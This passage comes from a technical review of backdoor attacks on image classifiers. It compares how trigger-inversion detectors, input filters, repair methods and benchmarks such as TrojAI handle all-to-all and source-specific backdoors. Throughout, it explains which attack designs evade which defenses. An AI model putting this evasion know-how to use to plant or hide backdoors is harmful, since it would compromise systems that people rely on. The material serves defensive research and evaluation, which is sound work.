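Pairwise search found less than half of even the ordinary source-specific backdoors. This is a large improvement on the 6.5% that Tang and colleagues measured with label-by-label search, although one figure counts flagged networks and the other counts flagged target labels. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that inversion has more trouble reconstructing a faint trigger. They attribute the zero detection rates to features that poison samples share with the target class, which leave the network with no separate shortcut for the search to find.

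The researchers do not report how many clean networks the extended method flags. The zeros are an indirect clue, because a test that reacted to natural shortcuts would have flagged some of these 400 networks by accident. Unless they counted a detection only when the test found the right pair, their test must have been much stricter than the one in *UMD*, which may be why it missed backdoors. The two studies also inverted different kinds of trigger, small patches in one and patterns added to the whole image in the other.

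Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that moves nearly all the images to a target label. Xiang and colleagues instead measure the maximum achievable misclassification fraction, which is the largest share of images from class s that a pattern of limited size can send to label t. If the trigger is a visible object, such as a tennis ball in a picture of a dog, an attacker has to place it differently in each image to make it look natural, so the network learns to respond to it anywhere. They call this property spatial invariance and base their detector on it and on the trigger's robustness to small changes.

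Their method makes no assumption about the number of source classes or the trigger's shape and position, and it infers which classes are involved. They tested it on five datasets, five architectures and nine trigger objects. The method depends on the trigger being a visible object, so they pair it with a separate detector for faint patterns. Their method still requires K(K − 1) searches. It also assumes spatial invariance, which a trigger that always sits in the same corner violates. In their experiments, moving such a trigger by one row or column of pixels at test time severely weakened the attack.

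K-Arm reduces the computation that the searches need. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries each of several slot machines briefly and then spends most of the coins on those that seem to pay best. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) treats candidate backdoors as the machines and optimisation steps as the coins, so that unpromising candidates use little time. Wang, Yao and colleagues had already used a similar shortcut on YouTube Face. They stopped all the searches after about ten rounds and finished only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and a random 100 for comparison. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still identified the right target.

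### Checking whether a trigger works for other pairs

*UMD* tries to tell infected class pairs from naturally similar ones by checking whether the pattern found for one pair also works for others. In an all-to-all network, a search for the smallest pattern that turns a 3 into a 4 should recover something close to the attacker's trigger. The same pattern then also turns a 7 into an 8. In a clean network, the smallest change that turns a 3 into an 8 closes the 3's two loops, and that change doesn't turn a 1 into a 2.

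The method has four steps:

1. It inverts a trigger for every ordered pair of classes, using a handful of clean images per class.
2. It calculates the transferability from each pair to every other. For pairs a and b, this is the share of images from b's source class that the network sends to b's target when they carry the pattern found for a.
3. It builds a set of suspicious pairs, starting with the two that have the highest transferability and adding one pair at a time, with no source class appearing twice. It keeps the set that scores best. The score is high if the patterns in the set work well on one another's pairs and badly on all other pairs.
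4. It compares the typical trigger size in the set with the sizes for all the pairs outside it, using a median and a MAD calculated only from the outside pairs.

The last step fixes two weaknesses of the ordinary test. Infected pairs can't inflate the MAD if the calculation excludes them, and one naturally close pair can't cause an alarm by itself because the method takes the median over the whole set. The threshold also rises with the number of comparisons, since the smallest of many harmless triggers is likely to look unusual. For an all-to-all backdoor, the threshold is about 3.2 with ten classes and 4.0 with 43, compared with 2 in Neural Cleanse.

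*UMD* proves that, with a perfectly successful attack and perfect inversion, transferability between two infected pairs is at least as high as from an infected pair to a clean one. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the difference is large enough in practice.

The researchers trained 280 attacked networks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The attacker used either a local patch or an X-shaped pattern added to the whole image. The table shows how many networks each detector flagged on the first two datasets. The all-to-all mapping here assigns each class one target at random instead of using the cyclic shift. PT-RED searches every pair of classes for a small additive pattern. ABS looks for individual neurons that control the backdoor, and MNTD is a classifier trained to tell attacked networks from clean ones.

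| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: all-to-one | CIFAR-10: all-to-all | GTSRB: clean | GTSRB: all-to-one | GTSRB: all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40% | 55% | 30% | 10% | 85% | 35% |
| PT-RED | 30% | 55% | 45% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| ABS | fixed | 90% | 20% | fixed | 35% | 10% |
| MNTD | fixed | 45% | 0% | fixed | 25% | 0% |
| K-Arm | fixed | 100% | 45% | fixed | 100% | 75% |
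| UMD | 10% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 95% | 100% |

"Fixed" means the researchers used clean and attacked networks to choose a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate over all datasets and settings. This gives ABS, MNTD and K-Arm an advantage that a real defender would not have.

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged all-to-all networks less often than clean ones, so an alarm was not evidence of an all-to-all backdoor. PT-RED also flagged all-to-all networks less often than clean ones on GTSRB, where it flagged four out of five clean networks, probably because the 1,806 class pairs offer many natural shortcuts. Neural Cleanse also missed nearly half of the all-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10, possibly because half of the networks had a trigger spread over the image, which it was not designed to find.

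K-Arm was the best of the older methods, and its results show most clearly how much detection depends on the mapping. It found every all-to-one backdoor on both datasets but only 45% and 75% of the all-to-all ones. *UMD* suggests that K-Arm does fairly well because it can invert a trigger for a single source-target pair, and an all-to-all backdoor consists of many such pairs.

UMD's detection rate hardly depends on the mapping. On Imagenette it found 90% of the all-to-one and all ten of the all-to-all backdoors, and it flagged 20% of the clean networks. The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 comes from only ten clean networks, and one alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The method also identifies the infected pairs, which a defender needs for repair. In the all-to-all networks that it detected, it found 98% of these pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on GTSRB and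 65% on Imagenette. The researchers attribute the low Imagenette figure to natural shortcuts.

For additive patterns, UMD worked better with fewer clean images per class than its default of ten, as long as it had more than one. A pattern that has to work on many images tends to pick up real features of the target class. Such a pattern also transfers between harmless class pairs with the same target, which UMD treats as a sign of a backdoor.

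### Backdoors with only one infected pair

UMD's tests included mappings that cover only some classes. When two CIFAR-10 source classes had a target each, UMD and K-Arm both found 90% of the attacks, and Neural Cleanse found 20%. Transferability needs at least two infected pairs, so an attack with a single source class and a single target has no other infected pair for the pattern to transfer to. *UMD* says that the method still works on such attacks in practice because of collateral damage to other classes.

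UMD therefore depends on the attacker's carelessness, as Neural Cleanse does. A backdoor with one source class and enough cover samples to prevent the damage should be much harder for UMD to detect than the single-pair attacks that leak. UMD also relies on trigger inversion, so triggers made of target-class features, which completely defeated the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse, would probably make detection harder for UMD too. These are inferences from how the method works, and a test on TaCT or CASSOCK networks would settle them.

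### Detectors that do not search for a trigger

ABS and MNTD don't compare labels by trigger size, but they depend on other assumptions about the attack. ABS relies on one or a few neurons carrying the backdoor, which Qiu and colleagues found is rarely the case. ABS missed an all-to-one backdoor with a success rate near 100% when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data, a common poisoning rate. An all-to-all backdoor is even less likely to depend on a single neuron, because it has to combine the trigger with every class.

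MNTD learns from example networks that the defender trains with and without backdoors, so it depends on the attacks in those examples, which cannot cover every possible mapping. This may be why it found no all-to-all networks on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. It did poorly on all-to-one backdoors too, finding only 45% and 25% of them. Qiu and colleagues report that small changes to its settings can make it fail.

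Two more recent detectors, MM-BD and FreeEagle, need no clean images. MM-BD calculates, for each class, the largest margin by which its logit can exceed all the others for any input. It assumes that poisoning inflates the target class's margin regardless of trigger type or the number of source classes, so it suits source-specific backdoors better than a search for a universal pattern. But MM-BD still looks for an outlier among the K margins, so an all-to-all backdoor, which makes every class a target, should evade it much as it evades Neural Cleanse. FreeEagle optimises activations in a middle layer so that the network recognises each class in turn, then checks whether the same activations also raise the score of some other class. It therefore examines source-target pairs, as the pairwise searches do, without reconstructing the trigger.

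## Tests of input filters, poison-resistant training and model repair

Trigger inversion tests whether a trained network has a backdoor. Other defenses check each input before the network classifies it, limit the influence of poisoned data during training, or repair the network as a precaution. Most of these defenses do not compare labels with one another, so they avoid the outlier problem that defeats Neural Cleanse. But many still assume that the trigger works on any image and always produces the same label.

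### Filters that move the trigger to other images

STRIP blends each incoming image with a set of randomly chosen clean images and records the network's predictions for the blends. If the incoming image is clean, the predictions usually have high entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If it carries an all-to-one trigger, nearly every blend gets the target label and the entropy is low. STRIP therefore rejects images with low entropy.

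SentiNet finds the part of an image that most influences the prediction, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many the network then misclassifies. A large patch could cause errors just by covering the object, so SentiNet also pastes noise over the same area and measures how confident the network remains. It rejects an image if the pasted part causes many misclassifications while the noise leaves confidence high.

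A source-specific backdoor undermines both filters. Suppose the trigger turns only 7s into 0s. A triggered 7 blended with a 3 is then classified as a 0 only if the network still recognises the 7. Pasting the trigger onto clean images changes the prediction only for the 7s, apart from any false triggering on other digits.

Tang and colleagues tested both filters on networks attacked with TaCT, using 4,000 images, half of them with the trigger. The table gives the share of clean images that each filter rejected when it caught 95% of the triggered ones. For the second row, they supplied STRIP with the source class, so it blended each input only with images of that class.

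| Filter | GTSRB: source-agnostic | GTSRB: TaCT | CIFAR-10: source-agnostic | CIFAR-10: TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, source class known | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

STRIP and SentiNet did only somewhat better against TaCT on GTSRB than a filter that rejects images at random, which would have to reject 95% of the clean images to catch 95% of the triggered ones. SentiNet failed even though Tang and colleagues assumed that the defender had already located the trigger exactly.

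STRIP does better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB because a random clean image is more likely to belong to the source class (one in 10 versus one in 43), and a blend with a source-class image is more likely to activate the backdoor. This advantage mostly disappears at higher detection rates. At 99% detection, STRIP rejected 71.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, or 39.4% when given the source class. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to blending, which destroys some of the features that identify the source class. A real defender would not know the source class, and trying every class in turn would add false alarms.

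They did not test these filters on all-to-all backdoors. STRIP should fail there too, because the label of a blend would depend on which of the two objects the network recognised, much as it does for clean images. SentiNet should catch an all-to-all trigger if it counts any change of label, because the trigger changes the label of almost every image it is added to. If it counts only changes to the suspicious image's own predicted label, about one in ten images would qualify on CIFAR-10.

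### Scanning for neurons that carry the backdoor

Qiu and colleagues describe the procedure of ABS, the neuron-based detector from the previous section:

1. ABS runs clean images through the network and picks a neuron. It holds the other neurons in that layer at their usual values, varies the chosen one, and records how the score of each label responds.
2. It selects the ten neurons that most strongly raise the score of a particular label over some range of values.
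3. For each of these, it searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron.
4. If one of the patterns sends more than 88% of clean images to the label, ABS reports a backdoor.

Under TaCT, a single neuron may not be enough to produce the target label, because the trigger may activate several neurons and the response also depends on features of the source class. Tang and colleagues trained 320 networks with TaCT and 320 clean ones on CIFAR-10. When ABS was set to catch 95% of the attacked networks, it also flagged 64.3% of the clean ones. When it was set to catch 99%, it flagged 97.1% of the clean ones. They report that ABS did about as well as their own method, SCAn, on conventional backdoors, but give no figures.

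Qiu and colleagues found that ABS missed conventional backdoors at an 11% poisoning rate. They also built a harder case by keeping every weight of the backdoored network within 0.01 of its value in a clean network, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The attack still succeeded on more than 99.7% of triggered images. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the best pattern that ABS found worked on 56.0% of images in the backdoored network and 57.7% in the clean one. For a ResNet18, the figures were 21.8% and 21.2%. ABS is therefore sensitive to the network's architecture, which may explain why the two teams disagree about conventional backdoors. Tang and colleagues' comparison is still informative, because the same team found that ABS worked on one kind of backdoor and failed on the other.

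### Six defenses against several targets

Wang, Tian and colleagues tested six defenses against all-to-X backdoors, using the same CIFAR-10 network and trigger as in their poisoning experiments. The defenses were Neural Cleanse, two input filters, two methods for training on poisoned data, and one repair method.

The input filter SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values, while IBD-PSC multiplies the parameters of the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations between other layers. Both filters assume that the network has overfitted to the trigger, so that these changes alter its prediction for a clean image but not for a triggered one. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested this assumption for IBD-PSC. As they amplified more layers, predictions for triggered images stayed stable when the backdoor had one target but changed quickly when it had two or more. A plausible explanation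 is that a network that has to recognise the object before relabelling it is as vulnerable to distortion as an ordinary classifier.

Anti-backdoor learning relies on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. It sets aside the training images whose loss falls fastest in the early epochs and later trains the network to unlearn them. The Victim and the Beneficiary relies on the same difference in speed, using a poisoned network to sort the data for a second network that should stay clean. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that poisoned images were learned faster with one target class but not with ten. With ten, the loss in the early epochs was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones, so a defender who set aside the fastest-learned images would have picked mostly clean ones.

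Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images hardly activate, on the assumption that some neurons serve mainly the backdoor. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that this fails when a backdoor has several target classes, because the network uses the same neurons to recognise the original class of clean and triggered images. The argument is incomplete, since the network also has to detect the trigger. Removing filters that respond only to the trigger, like those in Gu and colleagues' all-to-all digit networks, should disable the backdoor whatever its mapping.

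The researchers had to adapt some of the defenses. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC normally reject inputs, so they used them to select 1% of the training images and then applied the unlearning step from anti-backdoor learning. They lowered the learning rate for unlearning because the original rate badly damaged accuracy on unpoisoned data. For fine-pruning, they removed 20% of the channels in one layer but did not mention the method's second step, fine-tuning.

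#### Results at a 5% poisoning rate

With one target, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of triggered images without a defense and on less than 12.1% with any of the six defenses. With several targets, its success rate stayed above 70% in half of the settings. The table gives the success rate against two of the defenses, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Targets | The Victim and the Beneficiary | IBD-PSC |
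|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% ± 5.7 | 5.9% ± 8.6 |
| 5 | 58.9% ± 13.2 | 43.0% ± 35.6 |
| 8 | 85.7% ± 6.0 | 51.6% ± 34.0 |
| 10 | 85.4% ± 1.5 | 72.5% ± 9.1 |

Both defenses still worked against attacks with two targets, so having more than one target is not enough to evade them. A network can probably still learn a two-way split of ten classes quickly and overfit to the trigger. IBD-PSC also kept the One-to-N attack below 40% success at every number of targets. This supports the researchers' view that a single trigger with several targets is harder for all-to-one defenses to counter than several triggers with one target each.

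The standard deviations for IBD-PSC are large, so few individual networks have results close to the average. Five runs with attack success rates between zero and about 90% can only have a standard deviation near 35 if some of them lie close to each extreme. With five or eight targets, IBD-PSC seems to have nearly removed the backdoor in some runs and hardly affected it in others. Wang, Tian and colleagues likewise note that some defenses occasionally succeed when there are two targets.

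#### Results with less poison

The team repeated the tests at lower poisoning rates, using both the usual mappings and mappings they had optimised to strengthen the attack. After the defense, attack success was higher with the optimised mappings in 58 of 72 settings. The table shows the results for eight targets.

| Defense | 0.2% poison | 0.4% poison | 0.6% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, with repair | 47.8% ± 23.7 | 64.7% ± 16.2 | 81.0% ± 1.0 |
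| IBD-PSC | 46.6% ± 4.4 | 57.3% ± 8.5 | 66.0% ± 6.6 |
| SCALE-UP | 48.8% ± 8.1 | 70.2% ± 3.1 | 74.7% ± 1.6 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0.9% ± 0.4 | 19.0% ± 3.7 | 62.6% ± 6.4 |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary | 67.8% ± 6.2 | 84.4% ± 2.8 | 88.0% ± 4.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 47.4% ± 9.8 | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 64.9% ± 30.0 |

Low rates in the first column are partly due to a weak attack. The cyclic all-to-all attack at a 0.2% poisoning rate succeeded only 43.8% of the time without a defense. Three defenses had little effect, with success rates of 40.9% under Neural Cleanse, 37.9% under SCALE-UP and 35.0% under IBD-PSC. Fine-pruning roughly halved the success rate, to 23.1%.

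Anti-backdoor learning was the exception, keeping attack success below 4% at a poison rate of 0.2% for every number of targets and both kinds of mapping. Its advantage shrank quickly as the poison rate rose. With two targets and the optimised mapping, the attack still succeeded 3.9% of the time at 0.2% poison, 51.4% at 0.4% and 77.1% at 0.6%.

It is not clear why anti-backdoor learning worked at the lowest poisoning rate. At that rate CIFAR-10 contains only 100 poison samples, so at least 400 of the 500 images that the method sets aside must be clean. Unlearning clean images could damage the network's ability to recognise objects, which would also lower the success of any attack that depends on the object's class. This cannot be ruled out from the tables, which omit clean accuracy after the defense. But SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC used the same unlearning step on the same number of images, and both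 left the eight-target attack with a success rate above 46%. Anti-backdoor learning may have picked out the poison more accurately, or its training schedule may have kept such a weak backdoor from forming.

The Victim and the Beneficiary showed the opposite pattern with two targets. With the optimised mapping, attack success after this defense was 66.4% at 0.4% poison and 37.5% at 0.6%. With a random mapping, it was 4.6% at 5% poison. More poison should make the two-target backdoor quicker to learn and therefore easier for this method to find. With eight targets, the method seems to have helped the attacker. The optimised attack succeeded 84.4% of the time at 0.4% poison after this defense, compared with about 80% at 0.5% poison without a defense. The reason may be that the method trains for 150 epochs in two stages, compared with 100 for an undefended network, and better recognition of the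 objects would raise the maximum attack success.

The team that designed the attack ran these tests and had to choose settings for defenses that other people had written. However, the attack was not adaptive, meaning that the team did not modify it to evade a particular defense. The optimised mappings only make the backdoor easier to learn. An attacker who also planned for the defense would probably do better, so the defenses' failures are more convincing than their few successes.

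### Repair with clean data

Most evidence that existing defenses can remove all-to-all backdoors comes from repair methods that fine-tune the whole network on a small set of clean images. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that a network that learns both a clean task and a backdoor ends up in a sharper minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. If so, moving the network to a flatter minimum should remove the backdoor, and this argument does not depend on which labels the attacker chose.

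Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Computing it at every step is too expensive. If no eigenvalue is negative, the largest cannot exceed their sum, which is the trace of the matrix, and the trace of the Fisher information matrix F approximates this sum. F needs only first derivatives. The method therefore minimises

ℒ(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σᵢ F̄ᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

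where ℒ is the ordinary loss on the clean images, θ the weights, θ̄ their values before the repair, F̄ the Fisher matrix at those values, and η_F and η_r adjustable constants. The second term flattens the minimum. The third holds a weight near its old value if it matters for clean images. A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix, which reduces one example layer from 819,200 adjustable numbers to 256. On CIFAR-10 it repairs a network in about 21 seconds.

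Karim and colleagues prove only that a backdoored network has a higher upper limit on its sharpness, not that it is actually sharper. Their experiments give stronger evidence. In eight attacked networks, the largest eigenvalue ranged from 514 to 718, and for the simple patch attack the repair lowered it from 574 to 2.8. The accuracy figures for these networks match those of the all-to-one versions of the attacks, so the measurements do not show whether an all-to-all backdoor produces the same sharpness.

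The repair was tested on all-to-all attacks with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The table compares it with three other methods. Neural attention distillation and sharpness-aware fine-tuning both retrain the network, while adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to changes in their weights. The BPPA attack hides its trigger by reducing the number of colours in the image.

| | Patch | Blended pattern | BPPA |
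|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before repair | 88.34% | 88.67% | 92.51% |
| Attack success before repair | 100% | 100% | 99.60% |
| After neural attention distillation | 4.58% | 6.76% | 20.19% |
| After adversarial neuron pruning | 3.13% | 4.56% | 9.87% |
| After sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.78% | 2.83% | 8.97% |
| After Fisher-information purification | 1.93% | 1.44% | 6.10% |
| Clean accuracy after Fisher-information purification | 86.29% | 85.79% | 91.16% |

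Karim and colleagues conclude that all-to-all attacks are harder to defend against than all-to-one attacks. For the patch trigger, however, their own method reduced the attack success rate to 1.93% in the all-to-all case and 1.86% in the all-to-one case. All four methods appear to work far better than the six that Wang, Tian and colleagues tested.

The success rates before repair make this comparison doubtful. Karim and colleagues report that the patch attack succeeded on 100% of images with a clean accuracy of 88.34%, well above the ceiling for a single-trigger all-to-all attack. On ImageNet, one of their all-to-all attacks succeeded 97.58% of the time with a clean accuracy of 74.45%. They also report 100% for the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, where the attack's inventors measured 93.16%. They do not explain these figures, saying only that they distributed the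 target labels uniformly over the classes. The triggers may have carried information about the target, in which case the attacks would resemble several all-to-one backdoors and the repair results would be weak evidence about the cyclic shift.

The two studies also differ in ways that could make both sets of results correct. The six defenses that Wang, Tian and colleagues tested include neither the purification method nor the three methods it was compared with on all-to-all attacks. Most of the six work by detecting poison, a trigger or overfitting, and the all-to-all mapping interferes with each of these. Fine-tuning on clean images does not depend on detection, and it may overwrite a backdoor that combines the trigger with class features as easily as any other. The poisoning rate also differs, at 10% in one study and at most 5% in the other. Testing purification on an all-to-all network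 with an attack success rate near its ceiling would help to settle the question.

Karim and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, which they call the label correction rate, but their figures appear to cover only all-to-one versions. The rate for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 was 86.82%, close to the repaired network's clean accuracy of 89.32%, so the repair restored almost all the labels it could.

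They tested their own defense, and their one adaptive attack was again an all-to-one patch attack. The attacker added a sharpness penalty to the training loss so that the backdoored network would already sit in a flat minimum before repair. This made the backdoor harder to implant, and at the strongest penalty its success rate fell from 100% to 76.04%. The repair then reduced it to 6.95%, compared with 1.86% without the penalty. The penalty gave the attacker little benefit because it weakened the attack more than the defense, but an all-to-all attacker might face a different trade-off.

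The evidence on repairing source-specific backdoors is less encouraging. None of the 14 attacks in Karim and colleagues' main comparison uses cover samples to restrict the trigger to certain classes. The closest is the composite attack, whose trigger combines two ordinary classes. It survived purification better than any other attack on CIFAR-10. Its success fell from 93.20% to 14.60%, and only 60.64% of triggered images got their correct label back. Tang and colleagues tried two other repair methods on TaCT in 100 experiments on CIFAR-10. The first, which uses a generative network to clean the model, lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%, and the second, which compares the model with a copy fine-tuned on noisy data, lowered it from 98% to 92%.

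## What backdoor benchmarks and detection competitions include

In nearly all the tests described so far, teams trained their own networks to evaluate their own attack or defense. With a shared test bed, an organiser trains the networks or fixes the list of attacks, and every defense is tested on the same ones. Researchers can learn about all-to-all and source-specific backdoors this way only if the organiser included them.

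### Toolkits and BackdoorBench

A toolkit is a library of attack and defense code whose users choose the label mapping themselves. Examples include TrojanZoo and BackdoorBox, which Wang, Tian and colleagues used for all six defenses they tested. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists what TrojanZoo's creators studied with the toolkit, and the list includes trigger size, trigger transparency and data complexity but not the label mapping.

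BackdoorBench is a toolkit with published results and code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Wu and colleagues ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses on four datasets and four architectures, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 11,492 combinations. They classify the attacks by the attacker's access, the properties of the trigger, and whether the poison samples keep their correct labels, but not by the mapping from source to target classes. They define attack success as the share of triggered images assigned to "the target class".

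The 20 attacks include TaCT, which is source-specific, and Marksman, which lets the attacker choose any target. Wu and colleagues mention the all-to-all version of BadNets when they review earlier work, but list BadNets only once among their attacks. Their analysis discusses ten attacks by name, but not TaCT or Marksman.

The results still suggest that the poisoning rate, whatever the label mapping, may explain some of the conflicting findings on all-to-all backdoors. Karim and colleagues found that repair methods removed such backdoors from networks trained on 10% poisoned data, while fine-pruning often failed in Wang, Tian and colleagues' tests at 5% or less. In BackdoorBench, attack success after fine-pruning and three other repair methods based on fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined plain fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data.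 At a 5% poisoning rate, the attacked network already classified 99% of those images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed it. At 10%, the figure was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the network much more.

BackdoorBench also shows that networks can learn poison samples slowly even when the backdoor has one target. With the small BadNets patch, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poison samples than on clean images, although the attack eventually succeeded. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random image changes during training disrupt such a small trigger. Slow learning is therefore not a reliable sign of several targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues' explanation for their own networks is still sound, because they compared one target with ten under the same trigger and training.

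Wu and colleagues add the attack success rate after a defense to the recovery rate and measure how far the sum falls short of 100%. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes, through GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that recovery is harder with more classes, but ordinary recognition errors explain much of the trend. One of their clean networks is only 57.81% accurate on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave a shortfall of about 42 points. Recognition errors don't explain why the shortfall was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, since networks classify GTSRB's traffic signs more accurately.

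### A competition with one mapping

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested how hard it is to find backdoors designed to evade detection. Under the rules in its *Tracks*, every attack is all-to-one with a random target label. The organisers trained equal numbers of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB.

| Track | Networks for training / validation / test | Task | Score |
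|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | Tell attacked networks from clean ones | AUC |
| Target label | 500 / 500 / 1,000 | Name the attacker's target class | Accuracy |
| Trigger synthesis | 500 / 500 / 1,000 | Find the position and shape of the trigger | Overlap with the true trigger |
| Evasive Trojans | Entrants train 200 MNIST networks | Avoid detection | Highest AUC of any detector, lower is better |

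AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

To make detection hard, the organisers inserted backdoors by fine-tuning clean networks instead of training from scratch, and added loss terms that kept the backdoored networks similar to clean ones. They also trained the networks to respond only to the exact trigger. The target-label track assumes that each network has one target label, whereas an all-to-all backdoor has a target for each source class. In the evasion track, the organisers specified the trigger and target label for each network, so entrants could disguise the weights but could not switch to an all-to-all mapping, the change that defeated most detectors in *UMD*.

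One of the four baseline detectors also depends on there being a single target. It adds random triggers to images, averages the network's output probabilities over those images, and treats low entropy as suspicious. The idea is that a carelessly trained backdoor responds to many triggers besides the attacker's. Suppose a perfectly accurate network has ten equally common classes and its backdoor responds to every random trigger. The average then has these entropies:

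| Network | Share of predictions for each class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% for all ten | 2.30 |
| All-to-one | 100% for the target | 0 |
| Source-specific, one source | 20% for the target, none for the source, 10% for the rest | 2.16 |
| All-to-all | 10% for all ten | 2.30 |

The detector cannot distinguish the all-to-all network from the clean one, even though the backdoor relabels every image. The source-specific network differs only slightly from a clean one, and ordinary variation between networks could hide the difference.

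### TrojAI's image rounds

The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. NIST, the US standards institute, helped build the datasets and ran the tests. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The networks cover image classification, language, reinforcement learning and other tasks, and 6,790 of them are in the six image-classification datasets.

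Teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on hidden networks, which kept the teams from inspecting them by hand. NIST used another hidden set to check whether teams had adapted their software to the test scores.

Most of the image networks classify synthetic traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. A trigger is either a coloured polygon on the sign or an Instagram-style filter over the whole picture. The table covers the five image-classification rounds devoted to detection.

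| Round | Training / test networks | What the trigger depends on | Triggers per attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 100 | Works on every class | 1 |
| 2 | 1,104 / 144 | Works on one, two or all classes | 1 |
| 3 | 1,008 / 288 | Works on one, two or all classes | 1 |
| 4 | 1,007 / 288 | May also need to meet other conditions | 1 or more |
| 11 | 288 / 216 | May need the right position, colour or texture | 1, 2 or 4 |

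*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) tests a detector on the early TrojAI rounds and gives the source classes for Rounds 1 to 3. TrojAI (2020) announced the change to multiple triggers and additional conditions in *Round4 Is Now Live*. *Selective Amnesia* (2022), a study of backdoor removal, describes the backdoors in the image rounds as either universal or specific to one source label.

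Source-specific backdoors may be the majority in Round 2. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists the number of attacked classes (one, two or all) as one of three factors that the organisers deliberately varied, but does not give the share of networks at each level. If the shares were equal, about 184 of the 552 attacked training networks would be all-to-one and 368 would be source-specific. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes Round 3, which repeated the design and added adversarial training, a method that makes networks more resistant to small malicious changes in the input.

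TrojAI also used cover samples, which Reese and colleagues describe without saying how many there were or giving false-trigger rates. According to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, in Round 11 the organisers greatly increased the number of triggers that have no effect and also put some into the training data of clean networks. A network's ability to recognise a polygon therefore no longer implied that it had a backdoor.

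A trigger in Round 11 may work only in one part of the sign, so the organisers can use the same polygon for two targets, and the network outputs one or the other depending on the polygon's position. The backdoor has several targets, but it is not all-to-all in the sense used here, because the target depends on where the attacker puts the polygon. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that work on every class, triggers tied to a source class, and triggers that depend on position or colour. None of the backdoors they describe uses one unchanged trigger to send different classes to different targets.

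The ceiling on all-to-all success does not explain the omission, because the networks in Rounds 1 to 3 are more than 99% accurate and an all-to-all backdoor could succeed on nearly every triggered image. The ceiling can exclude all-to-all backdoors from a collection when the networks are less accurate. The evasion track of the Trojan Detection Challenge required an average attack success rate of at least 97%, which all-to-all backdoors can reach on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where their ceiling is well below 97%.

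### How the mix of backdoors affects a score

TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid that penalty, for example by never reporting 0 or 1. The programme eventually made AUC its main score.

AUC has a simple property that makes the composition of a test set easy to analyse. If the attacked networks fall into types with shares s₁, s₂, … and a detector has AUC A₁, A₂, … on each type against the same clean networks, its overall score is

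AUC = s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + …

If a fraction s of the backdoored networks are all-to-one, a detector that ranks all of them above every clean network and guesses on the other mappings scores s + (1 − s)/2.

| Test set | All-to-one share | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 100% | 1.00 |
| A set with 10% other mappings | 90% | 0.95 |
| TrojAI Rounds 2 and 3, if the levels were equally common | 33% | 0.67 |

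The detector would score perfectly in the Trojan Detection Challenge and poorly in TrojAI Round 2. If only a tenth of the backdoors had other mappings, failing on all of them would lower its AUC by 0.05, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error. Label errors can have effects of this size. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* reports that a software bug left two networks in the Round 1 test set labelled as poisoned although they contained no trigger. Since 50 networks in the set were labelled as poisoned, a perfect detector's expected AUC is about 0.98.

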